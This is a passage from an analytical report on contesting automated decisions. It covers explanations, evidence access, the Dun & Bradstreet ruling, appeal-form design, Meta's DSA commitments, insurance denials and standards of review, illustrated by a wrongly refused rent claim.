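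Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a similar case in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation that a lower ratio would have led to approval would alert her to the error, since she can work out that her ratio is already low enough. But many other changes could also have led to approval, and nothing ensures that the bank will tell her about the useful one. A bank that wanted to avoid a challenge could pick a true explanation that does not reveal the error.

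The two philosophers distinguish *recourse*, which helps someone get a better decision next time, from *contestability*, which gives them grounds to demand that an organisation reconsider the decision it has already made. Recourse treats the refusal as correct and addresses what the person should change, which is the problem with the advice in the poor notice. If the woman followed it, she might cut her hours and lose wages to qualify for help she was already entitled to.

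Advising someone and helping him contest a decision often require different facts as well, so one counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes. A rejected job applicant can act on advice to get another internship. To show discrimination, he may need to know that the employer would have interviewed him if he had been younger, which is useless as advice. The rent agency might still offer advice on qualifying later, because most of its refusals are correct, but that advice should come after the appeal instructions.

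Huang and Grote recommend showing people the data on file and asking them to confirm it, so that errors in the records can be found. They write that this guarantees any error will be discovered, which is too optimistic. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes an online experiment on how well people judge credit decisions when given different kinds of explanation. The errors in those decisions came either from wrong data or from flaws in the algorithm's logic. According to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, listing the data made wrong data harder to spot, though it helped people challenge flawed logic.

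The woman's refusal is closer to flawed logic, because the June figure is accurate and the software misread it. Listing her pay should therefore help. Someone refused because of a stranger's payroll record might overlook the wrong figure in a long list, which is a reason to show only the figures that decided the claim and ask a direct question about them. The agency can't judge the list by whether readers like it. Lewis Silkin's *FCA publishes research note on role of AI in credit decisions* (2025) reports that the FCA's participants welcomed the extra information and felt more confident about disagreeing with the algorithm, but the explanations did not help with every kind of error.

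### What would show that the decision was wrong

An explanation can look suspicious without proving a mistake in the case at hand. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, give the example of a model that seems to favour applicants who ask for larger loans, which an applicant would reasonably think is backwards. They prove that such a conflict with common sense shows that the model is wrong about at least one case similar to hers, but not necessarily about hers.

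They propose three kinds of evidence that should count for more:

- **Wrong facts.** The organisation used incorrect information, and correcting it would change the result.
- **Overlooked facts.** The person has relevant evidence that the software never considered, such as drafts showing that a student accused of cheating wrote her own essay.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Developers could have built many models that perform about as well as the one they chose, and some of those would have accepted her.

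The woman's payslip is strong evidence on the first two grounds, because it shows that £3,900 is not her regular wage and the software never used the payslip. She has it at home, so she only needs the agency to tell her that June's pay decided her claim.

The argument about disagreement does not show how likely a particular refusal is to be wrong. Suppose an organisation trains 100 equally good models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept her. Either way, at least 30 of them are wrong about her. The researchers correctly conclude that a model drawn at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong, but that is not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If she should be refused, the 30 models that accept her are wrong, and the organisation's model, which refused her, is right. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to look at her case, but not in itself a reason to reverse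 the decision. Agreement isn't proof of a correct decision either, as Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed.

Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that access to evidence matters more than explanation when people challenge an automated decision. He collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025 and recorded whether the challengers had obtained evidence about how the system treated them. In the cases that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. He counted a judgment, an order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000 as a win. Among challengers with evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference to the outcome. The four challengers who received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

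Stewart warns that these figures do not show that evidence causes people to win. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and a strong case may make it easier to obtain evidence. He also classified every case himself, and in borderline cases he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. This made people with a good case more likely to end up in the group with evidence. The group without evidence is tiny, with 11 finished cases in one of his tables and 13 in another.

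Government agencies and well-funded campaign groups brought many of the cases, so the results may not apply to one person with a refusal letter. The results are more relevant to discrimination complaints, which usually depend on evidence that the organisation holds. To address this, Stewart proposes letting a refused person test the system with altered details. In his example, an employer's software gives Maria, aged 58, a score of 0.42. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, enough to pass. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

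If the rent agency offered such a test, the woman could enter £1,300 for June and see the refusal change to an approval. This would prove that the June figure decided her claim, but she would still need the payslip to show that £1,300 was her regular pay. The test would be less useful to someone who has no idea what went wrong. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after a personality test. They suggest that people like him may need a caseworker to help them choose what to test. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss the effect of a combination. A model might reject a black woman but accept an otherwise identical white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. Ten yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 1,023 combinations, but Stewart would allow only 50 tests.

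### The *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

The leading European case on explanations began when a mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, but the company objected that this was a trade secret.

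In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic data about her had "equal weighting". The score it sent her indicated very good credit, which did not explain why the operator had refused her. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told her nothing more. CK challenged this decision, and a Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to tell her. An expert had advised the Vienna court that she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The company would also have had to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

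In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges confirmed that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of the result. The main purpose of that right is to let people give their views and contest the decision. The Court therefore required the company to:

- describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used;
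- do so concisely and in plain language, however complex the system;
- explain why the result it sent her differed from the one that led to the refusal, if the Vienna court confirmed that difference.

A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual, which explains how much the result would have changed with different data.

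By itself, this last point would leave people with the problem Huang and Grote describe, since the company could choose an unhelpful counterfactual. But the Court also pointed out that another part of the same article gives people access to the data, so that they can check its accuracy. The rent claimant would need her data to see the £3,900 and the explanation to see that the agency had treated it as her regular pay.

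The Court held that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

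CK relied on a right that applies when someone asks for information, so the judgment does not prescribe the contents of a rejection notice. It does show that a poor explanation can lead to a long dispute. The case arose from a phone contract worth €120 a year, and the Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in her favour.

### What readers misunderstand in real notices

American lenders have long had to explain refusals. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, the notice must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and explain the right to dispute mistakes in it, according to United Way's *Adverse Action Notice*. The notice must also state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, the applicant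 has 60 days to ask for more details about the negative information.

The statement about the bureau corrects the belief that the bureau refused the application. *What's an Adverse Action Notice?*, from the credit-scoring company VantageScore, calls this belief fairly common among consumers, though it gives no figures. Someone who believes this may ask the bureau for reasons that only the lender knows. In the EU, the scoring company may itself count as the decision-maker after *SCHUFA*, so a notice there should explain which organisation can correct the data and which can change the result.

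CNN Money (2014) reported on a survey of American lenders about rejection notices. Only 10% translated them into Spanish. Almost half said that the lack of clear communication frustrated their customers, and 33% thought that clearer and simpler wording would help. Tips on improving a credit score were favoured by 38%, but these would be useful only for future applications and wouldn't help anyone find an error. VantageScore had set up a website where people could enter the reason code from their letter and get a simpler explanation, so some applicants evidently found the letter hard to understand on its own. The survey recorded lenders' opinions and did not test what applicants understood.

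Researchers showed more than 650 consumers a credit card's terms and a monthly statement, both in the form that US law requires, and asked what they meant. Many could not understand the documents, the researchers wrote in American Banker's *For many borrowers, Truth in Lending Act disclosures aren't enough*. A notice that complies with the law may therefore still be one that people can't use.

When the Federal Reserve tested financial disclosures on consumers, it found that small wording changes could greatly improve understanding, but that plain words were sometimes not enough without context. "Regular pay" in the improved rent notice may be an example. The words are simple, but a reader might wonder whether they include overtime. The three monthly figures may help show what the agency means, but the agency would have to test the notice on real claimants to find out.

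*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, using the messages moderators leave when they remove content. Users were more likely to keep posting without further trouble after a message from a bot than after one from a human moderator or a shared team account. Longer explanations seemed to reduce repeat violations in routine cases but could backfire in serious ones.

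The researchers measured how users behaved, not whether they understood the notices. They counted users as compliant unless they posted much less or had an unusually high share of later posts removed. A user who lost an acceptable post, didn't understand why and carried on posting about something else would therefore count as compliant. A platform that chose its wording by this measure might end up with notices that people quietly accept even when the platform is wrong.

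### Reasons to give less detail

Organisations worry that people will use detailed reasons to game the system. Huang and Grote take this seriously, and add that people who are already well off would find it easiest, so disclosure could increase inequality. The risk depends on what the organisation reveals. Learning that her employer reported £3,900 for June doesn't help the woman cheat, because she can't change its records. But if the agency revealed how large a mismatch triggers a fraud investigation, a dishonest claimant could keep the mismatch just below that threshold. The agency can therefore give her the figures and the income rule while keeping its fraud checks private.

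Letting people test the system is riskier, since repeated queries could let someone copy the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote accept a limit on queries for this reason. Stewart proposes his cap of 50 partly to prevent such copying, and would let only licensed representatives test fraud detection systems. He notes that testers have checked American landlords for discrimination since 1968 despite similar fears about gaming. The comparison is loose, though, because a tester gets one answer from each landlord rather than a precise score to try to improve.

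Secrecy is a weaker objection to a good notice than it appears. Companies are likely to guard their formulas most closely, and the EU Court held that a formula would not be an adequate explanation anyway. The rent agency can disclose a claimant's own pay and the rule it applied without publishing any code. A credit scoring company has a better argument for secrecy, because its choice of factors may be a large part of what it sells. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, however, it has to make that argument to a regulator or a court.

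Some kinds of information take more work to provide than others. Freiesleben and colleagues concede that training several models and considering everyone's extra evidence could be a heavy burden, but argue that if an organisation can't support people who want to challenge its decisions, it may be wrong to automate those decisions at all. The rent notice takes little extra work because the software already holds the three pay figures.

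Readers may still miss the important part of a long notice. The FCA's finding about lists of data supports this, as does the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Consumers benefit from simplified information disclosure*, a study of consumer credit advertising. Participants remembered more from simplified television advertisements, and making the financial details more visually prominent also helped. When participants chose between two loan offers, simpler information saved them time and effort, but most could already identify the better offer from the standard version.

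This is a reason to order the details sensibly, not to withhold them. The first page of the rent notice should give the refusal, its effect, the pay figures it was based on and the appeal deadline. The agency can put the rest of her data on a second page, for anyone who suspects the mistake is elsewhere.

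## Building an appeal route that people can use

The woman with the rent claim has read the improved notice and realised that the agency mistook her back pay for regular wages. She has until 14 August to appeal, which may mean finding a web page, signing in, filling in a form and sending documents. She could give up at any of these steps. The agency can make each step easier, but with trade-offs.

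| Step | What the agency can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form | Print its direct web address on the notice, beside the deadline | More appeals, including weak ones |
| Proving who she is | Accept a code from the notice instead of a password | Someone who steals the letter could file an appeal |
| Getting through the screens | Fill in what the agency already knows | Software work |
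| Giving reasons | Provide a text box, but let her leave it empty | Reading time, and some appeals that explain nothing |
| Sending evidence | Accept photos from a phone, now or later | Storage, security checks and more reading |
| Meeting the deadline | Accept a one-line appeal and wait for the documents | Cases stay open longer |
| Appealing by phone or post | Treat a call or letter as a full appeal | Staff to take calls and enter letters |
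| Getting help | Let a friend or adviser appeal for her | Checks that she has agreed |
| Knowing that it arrived | Send a receipt and show the appeal's progress | Staff have to keep the records up to date |

### Reaching and completing the form

If the notice gives only the agency's home page, the woman has to guess which menu leads to appeals. She may then be unable to sign in, because she applied by phone and never created an account. She should be able to file an appeal with her date of birth and a code printed on the notice, as long as the page doesn't then display her pay or address. Someone who stole the notice could at worst file an appeal she didn't want, which the agency would discover when it contacted her. Social media platforms need a route without a sign-in even more, since the user may be appealing the loss of the account itself.

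People drop out of long forms gradually. If 95% of the people who reach each screen continue to the next, 77% are left after five screens, 60% after ten and 36% after twenty. Real losses vary from screen to screen. More people will probably drop out at a screen that requires a document than at one where they only confirm their name, so the agency should record where people stop and fix the worst screen first. Putting all the questions on one page would reduce the number of screens but not the length of the form.

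The main screen of the rent agency's form could look like this:

> **What did we get wrong?**
>
> Choose as many as you like.
>
> - My June pay included money that I don't get every month
> - One of the pay figures is wrong
> - You didn't look at something I sent you
> - Something else
> - I'm not sure
>
> **Is there anything else we should know?** You can leave this box empty.
>
> **Do you have anything to show us?** A photo of a payslip or letter is fine. You can also send it later.

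The list of possible faults helps people who find writing hard, and the agency can use the answers to sort the appeals. But it covers only the faults the agency already knows about, so the form also needs a box where claimants can explain the problem in their own words. "I'm not sure" should be a valid answer, because a claimant is entitled to ask for a human review without first proving what went wrong.

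Reading attachments adds 100 hours of work a month if 1,000 people each send three documents and a reviewer spends two minutes on each document. This is still a sensible use of time, because the payslip proves that the woman was wrongly refused.

### Deadlines, other channels and receipts

The agency dated its notice 14 July, and the woman has a month from then to appeal. If the letter takes four days to arrive and her employer takes two weeks to send a copy of her payslip, she has 13 days left. If the agency won't accept an appeal without the evidence, she has only those 13 days to file one. It could instead accept "My June pay was back pay" by the deadline and give her longer to send the payslip.

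A longer deadline would help people who are ill or need advice, and the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain. But a longer deadline doesn't shorten the wait for an answer. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, told the ICO that its draft guidance underestimates what people lose while they challenge a decision. They have to follow the right procedure, gather evidence and wait, possibly without housing or food support. Some losses are permanent, such as when an employer gives the job to someone else. The rent agency could therefore let people mark an appeal as urgent if they face eviction.

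Some people can't use an online form, for instance because it doesn't work with their screen reader, so they need to be able to appeal by phone or post. An employee who takes an appeal by phone should type the reasons in the caller's own words, read them back and send the caller the same receipt that online users get. The employee can also ask questions that the form left out. If 300 people a month appealed by phone and each call took 20 minutes, the agency would need another 100 hours of staff time a month.

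A friend or an advice worker may notice the problem with the June figure before the woman does. The agency has to check that she agreed to the help, since an abusive partner could otherwise use an appeal to learn about her finances. Limiting the permission to this one appeal and sending her a copy of every message reduce that risk without requiring a separate application.

Once she has submitted the appeal, she needs proof:

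> **We have received your appeal**
>
> You sent it on 2 August, before the deadline. Your reference number is 48213.
>
> We have your reasons and one photo of your June payslip. You can use your reference number to add more documents.
>
> A member of staff will look at your claim, and we will reply by 2 September.

The list of documents matters because an upload can fail without the appellant noticing. An appellant may also not realise that a form is unfinished, so it should display "You have not appealed yet", and the agency should send a reminder before the deadline. A progress page can show whether the appeal is waiting for a reviewer, waiting for the appellant or decided. The page has to update when staff work on the case, because appellants would probably still phone the agency if it showed "received" for a month.

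### Meta's appeals without reasons

According to TechCentral.ie, Facebook and Instagram users in the EU could appeal when Meta, which owns both platforms, removed their posts, but they couldn't explain why they disagreed with the decision. Appealing was quick, but whoever decided the appeal had little more information than Meta had when it removed the post.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act on 30 April 2024. On 24 October 2025, it announced preliminary findings, including that Meta had failed to let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Neither Facebook nor Instagram appeared to let people explain an appeal or support it with evidence, according to RTÉ's *EU finds Meta and TikTok in breach of transparency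 rules*. For example, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that someone who had lost a Facebook page couldn't attach a document to prove it was theirs.

RTÉ also reports that the Irish media regulator passed on 97 complaints from the public for the investigation. Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its appeals process to comply. If the Commission had confirmed its findings, it could have fined Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, a maximum that TechCentral.ie puts at more than €12 billion.

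The European Commission accepted commitments from Meta on 30 November 2026 and made them legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out, until about the end of March 2027. According to The Brussels Times, it will add a text box where users can explain their appeal and let them attach up to three files.

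Under the deal, Meta will let people report illegal content within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 that this used to take. This is the deal's best-known figure, but it doesn't apply to appeals. Reporting and appealing are easy to confuse. Fakti.bg's *Meta avoids EU fine but changes Facebook and Instagram* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that people will no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content "or defend their freedom of expression online".

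Some of Meta's other changes to reporting would also suit an appeal form. Meta will fill in the post's web address and a signed-in user's name, and people will choose from common categories such as fraud instead of giving a legal explanation. It will also remove "emotionally manipulative language", including prompts to consult a lawyer before reporting. A benefits agency that advised claimants to get a lawyer before appealing could deter people who only need to send a payslip.

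The commitments leave open who will read the new text box. Ströbele Romero writes that Meta apparently automates some of its complaint handling as well as its moderation. Martha Dimitratou, who runs the campaign group Repro Uncensored, told her that the group had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who checks the attachments and what part automation plays, and the Commission to press for firm deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions. Her figures come from people who contacted a campaign group, so they don't show how common wrongful suspensions are. But her question about who checks the attachments is fair, because users will gain little from sending evidence if nobody looks at it.

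The Commission has closed these parts of its investigation, but it told Ströbele Romero that this doesn't mean it has found Meta compliant with all the rules on reporting content. The Commission can still open new proceedings.

### Where appeals get lost

The rent agency receives appeals from 200 of the 500 people it wrongly refuses each month. Suppose a neighbouring agency makes the same number of mistakes but has a vaguer notice, a longer form and less careful reviewers. Of its 500 wrongly refused claimants, 80% read the notice, half of those understand that they can appeal, and half of those finish the form:

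500 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 100 appeals

Its reviewers reverse 60 of the 100 refusals, so the agency corrects 12% of its errors. The table shows how many errors it would correct if it improved only one stage.

| Stage | Share who get through now | Errors corrected if the agency halves the loss | Errors corrected if nobody is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the notice | 80% | 68 | 75 |
| Understanding that they can appeal | 50% | 90 | 120 |
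| Finishing the form | 50% | 90 | 120 |
| Getting the refusal reversed | 60% | 80 | 100 |

The best single improvement is to help more people understand the notice or finish the form. Counting how many people drop out at each stage would not have shown this. The agency loses 100 people who don't read the notice and another 100 who don't finish the form. Getting the first 100 to read the notice would correct only 15 more errors, because most of them would still drop out later. Getting the other 100 to finish the form would correct 60 more, because they would only have the reviewer left to convince.

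Improvements also reinforce each other. Halving the losses in either understanding or finishing would correct 30 more errors, while halving both would correct 75 more, for a total of 135. A clearer notice is probably cheaper than a new form, so the agency might start there.

This calculation assumes that people who would otherwise have dropped out are as likely to get through the remaining stages as the people who already reach them. That may be optimistic, because someone who struggled with the notice may well struggle with the form. The agency should therefore check how many people actually get through each stage after each change.

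### How few patients appeal

American health insurance is a large real-world example of people not appealing. KFF, a health policy research organisation, studies health plans bought through the marketplaces set up under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). Its latest figures on denied claims are in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). Insurers denied 19% of claims for care from providers in their own networks, the same share as in 2023, according to Word & Brown's *ACA Plans Denied 19% Of In-Network Claims In 2024*. The data leave out 20 states and the District of Columbia.

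Patients appealed fewer than 263,000 of about 85 million denied claims, according to the KFF brief as quoted on the website Likelier. That is about three in every 1,000. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, so they reversed about 89,000, or roughly one in every 950 denials. The title and summary of KFF's *HealthCare.gov Insurers Denied Nearly 1 in 5 In-Network Claims in 2023* indicate that the year before was similar.

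KFF has also analysed requests for prior authorisation, the approval an insurer may require before a treatment. On average, marketplace insurers refused 18% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed 43% of the refusals that people appealed, according to Employer Coverage's *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace plans* (2026). None of these figures covers Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to government-run Medicare, so they can't show how often its members appeal.

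The other 84.7 million denied claims were not necessarily all lost chances to correct an error. The figures count claims, not patients, and a clinic may fix a billing code and submit the claim again. Some denials may cost the patient little or nothing. The 34% reversal rate is also not a reliable estimate for people who didn't appeal, because those who did may have had stronger cases.

Still, few people seem content with the system. In a KFF poll in January 2026, a third of insured adults said that in the past two years an insurer had refused to cover care their doctor had prescribed, and two-thirds called delays and denials a major problem.

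These figures don't show why patients don't appeal. One likely reason is the effort and waiting that EPIC describes, and another may be that people expect to lose. Dimitratou says that account holders describe their attempts to get redress under the Digital Services Act as largely unsuccessful, and that this makes them even less certain about their options. An insurer could reduce the effort and waiting with a shorter form, but it would have to decide appeals well, and be seen to do so, before people stopped expecting to lose.

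To learn why wrongly refused claimants don't appeal, the rent agency could call people whose refusals turned out to be wrong when caseworkers checked a random sample of files. It should first correct those refusals, without waiting for an appeal, and then ask whether the person read the notice, knew about the appeal and started the form. A random phone survey of people who didn't appeal would be less efficient. Only 300 of the 9,000 people who don't appeal each month were wrongly refused, so 100 calls would reach about three of them.

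### Whether a difficult form keeps out weak appeals

An organisation with few reviewers may think that a somewhat difficult appeal process is useful. On this view, people with strong cases will put up with a tedious form because they have more to gain, while people with weak cases will give up, leaving reviewers more time for each appeal.

This works only if people know how strong their cases are and find the form about equally hard. The woman may not know that back pay is a good argument until someone at the agency tells her. If she works long shifts and is looking for somewhere cheaper to live, she also has less time for the form than someone with a weak case who has the afternoon off. A tedious form tends to favor people with time, patience and good reading skills, regardless of how strong their cases are.

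Easier forms do create more work for reviewers. Suppose the neighbouring agency gets 400 appeals a month from people it rightly refused and 100 from people it wrongly refused. It simplifies the form, and the share of people who finish rises from 50% to 75% in both groups, so it now gets 600 and 150. At half an hour each, the extra 250 appeals take 125 hours. The reviewers correct 30 more wrong refusals, which is about four hours of work per correction. At the rate of false overrides in the rent agency's appeals, they would also wrongly grant two or three more claims. Several months of missing rent support is probably worth more to a claimant than four hours of a reviewer's time, but the agency might disagree because it pays the reviewers and doesn't bear the claimant's loss.

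If the agency doesn't hire anyone, reviewers will have 20 minutes for each appeal instead of 30. If that lowers the share of wrong refusals they catch from 60% to 40%, they would correct 60 of the 150, the same number as before. An agency that simplifies its form therefore has to budget for the appeals it will receive.

It is worth asking claimants for effort that helps the reviewer. Choosing which pay figure is wrong takes a claimant a minute and may save the reviewer ten, while searching for a hidden link doesn't help the reviewer at all. An agency that believes its current form filters out weak appeals can test this by giving a random half of refused claimants an easier form for a month, with enough reviewers for both groups. If the current form mainly stops weak appeals, reviewers should reverse the decision in a clearly smaller share of appeals made on the easier form. If they reverse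 about the same share, the current form is stopping strong and weak appeals alike.

### Letting AI draft the appeal

A claimant who finds the form daunting may ask a chatbot to write the appeal. The closest good evidence comes from an experiment on reporting illegal content. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 450 people in Germany handled a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal. Participants reported posts through a form modelled on Facebook's, where they chose the provision of German criminal law that a post broke and explained why.

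A third of the participants had no help. For another third, an AI assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short reason. The rest saw the assistant's arguments for and against several provisions, but it didn't select one. In both groups that had help, the researchers set up the assistant to be right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
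|---|---|---|
| Chose the right provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 3 min 24 s | 3 min 56 s |

The small difference in accuracy when the AI was right could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a single suggestion gives better results only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Below that rate, people do better with the arguments, though they need about half a minute longer.

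Neither kind of help improved people's explanations. Two trained coders rated the explanations on coverage of the legal requirements and depth of reasoning, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups. The reported results don't support the implication in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make explanations worse. Sekwenz and colleagues think the form itself may have raised the standard of everyone's explanations, because it already asked for the relevant legal elements and evidence.

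Unlike many people who appeal a decision, the participants were reporting somebody else's post, could earn a bonus for accuracy and didn't depend on the outcome to pay their rent. The researchers also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the experiment can't show whether AI help leads to more groundless reports. They warn that easier reporting could increase the number of reports and the cost of dealing with them.

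If the woman gives a chatbot only the refusal notice, it will have no information about her back pay. It might write three fluent paragraphs about hardship that never mention the back pay, or invent a reason for the June figure that she doesn't notice before sending the appeal. The reviewer would then waste time on a false claim and might trust her less.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest tools that point out gaps and prompt people for missing details without writing the legal argument for them. The rent agency could build one that asks, "Your June pay was three times your May pay. What was the extra money for?" It would copy her answer into the form in her own words and ask for the payslip. This would help someone who writes poorly or in a second language, and the reviewer would get a fact to check instead of a polished letter.

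Claimants will use other companies' tools whatever the agency offers, which further weakens the case for a difficult form. Such a form will do little to stop weak appeals from people with a good tool, but it will still lead people without one to give up on strong appeals. The agency also should not reject an appeal because it looks machine-written, since a payslip that shows arrears is equally good evidence whoever wrote the accompanying letter.

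## Deciding appeals and escalating repeated faults

The woman's appeal includes a photo of her June payslip, and the agency has until 2 September to answer it. A reviewer who reads the payslip will probably grant her claim. The agency also needs a way to use her case to find the other people the software refused for the same reason, since most of them haven't appealed.

### What a proper decision needs

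The reviewer should be someone who had no part in the refusal. A caseworker who confirmed the refusal would have to admit a mistake to reverse it, and might misread the file the same way again.

The reviewer needs the file as it stood on 14 July, including the pay figures and the rule the software applied, and everything the woman has sent since. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) ask in *Conceptualising Contestability* whether a reviewer may rely on the information the algorithm used. A complete ban would go too far here, because the payroll figures are accurate, but the reviewer should treat them as one piece of evidence and the payslip as another. If he only checks that payroll shows £3,900 for June, he will repeat the software's mistake.

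The agency can't give him the July file unless it kept one. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that organisations should keep records at every stage, from commissioning a system to dealing with its effects, so that someone can review both a single decision and the whole process. They call it "unwitting opacity" when staff don't record something because it never occurs to them that it will matter. Staff at the rent agency could easily fail to record that the software looks at only one month's pay. Keeping everything wouldn't solve this, because a reviewer with half an hour won't find that fact in 400 pages of logs.

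Once he has decided, the reviewer should write to her:

> **We have changed our decision. You will get help with your rent.** We refused your claim because we treated your June pay of £3,900 as your regular pay. Your payslip shows that £2,600 of it was back pay. Your regular pay is £1,300 a month, which is below the £1,900 limit. We will pay you from the date of your first claim. You will get the money we already owe you by 29 August. We have marked the back pay on your record so it doesn't affect later checks. If you think the amount is wrong, you can appeal to the independent tribunal by 22 September.

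The remedy has to reverse the refusal and undo the effects of the mistake. Without the backdated payment, she would lose the money for the weeks she spent waiting. Without the note on her record, the software could refuse her again at the next check. If she had to pay her landlord a late fee because of the refusal, the agency should consider reimbursing her for that too.

Someone who loses an appeal needs reasons even more. She can't tell whether anyone read her payslip if the letter doesn't mention it. Eder, Russo and colleagues add in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that clear reasons help people decide whether to go to court, and may save them from paying for a case they would lose. She should also be able to go straight to the tribunal if the agency hasn't replied by the 2 September deadline.

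### Fresh review and deferential review

In a *fresh review*, the reviewer decides the claim as if nobody had decided it before. In a *deferential review*, he asks only whether the first decision was reasonable given the information available at the time. The figures in the table are invented. The fresh review figures match the agency's existing results, and the deferential review figures are a guess at what a lighter check might achieve.

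| | Fresh review | Deferential review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does she qualify? | Was the refusal reasonable on the July file? |
| New payslip | Counts | Usually doesn't count |
| Result for the rent claim | Granted | Refusal probably stands |
| Time per appeal | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Wrong refusals corrected, out of 200 | 160 | 60 |
| Right refusals reversed, out of 800 | 10 | 2 |

For 1,000 appeals a month, fresh review corrects 100 more wrong refusals but also leads to eight more false overrides. It takes 333 more hours, or about three hours and twenty minutes for each extra correction.

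Deference makes sense when the first decision came from someone better placed to judge, such as an official who interviewed the claimant. Courts also have a constitutional reason to defer. In English judicial review, on which Cobbe and colleagues base their framework, a judge generally decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not what she would have done in its place. Neither reason applies to a first appeal against software that never processed the payslip, because the software made no judgement for the reviewer to defer to.

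A reviewer can judge a case afresh while still applying the existing rules. Appeals Centre Europe, a Dublin body that reviews decisions by social media platforms, looks at the disputed post for itself but decides whether the platform followed its own policies. The rent agency's reviewer should likewise apply the £1,900 limit, which he has no power to change. But he should be free to ignore the software's assumption that the latest month's pay is regular pay, because that is a programming shortcut and not an enacted rule.

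### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right answer

Appellants have views on how an organisation should review a decision. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and three colleagues had people choose between processes that differed in who did the review, how they did it and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. The kind of review and its speed mattered more to them than who the reviewer was, according to a summary by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*

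People may prefer human reviewers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) suggest in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people expect to influence a person more easily than an algorithm. In their online study, those who most wanted control over their lives also had the strongest preference for human reviewers. A reviewer who is swayed by a good story would please such people but might also grant the wrong claims.

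Offering an appeal doesn't reliably make a decision seem fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment on content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made people feel more in control or rate the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy. Some participants used their appeals to object to automation itself or to the system's inconsistency, problems that a reviewer of a single post could not have fixed. Wang and colleagues report that in a later experiment by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), which used an imaginary loan application, people valued explanations and a way to contest the decision, but adding a human supervisor made no difference to how fair it seemed. The two results may not conflict, since having a post removed is quite different from being refused a loan.

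Unlike those two experiments, a study of 1,919 American job seekers by Wang and colleagues varied how often the system was wrong. Each participant saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the one in each pair they would rather have judge them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and their other features varied independently of that rate.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people chose it |
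|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| A human reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 points |

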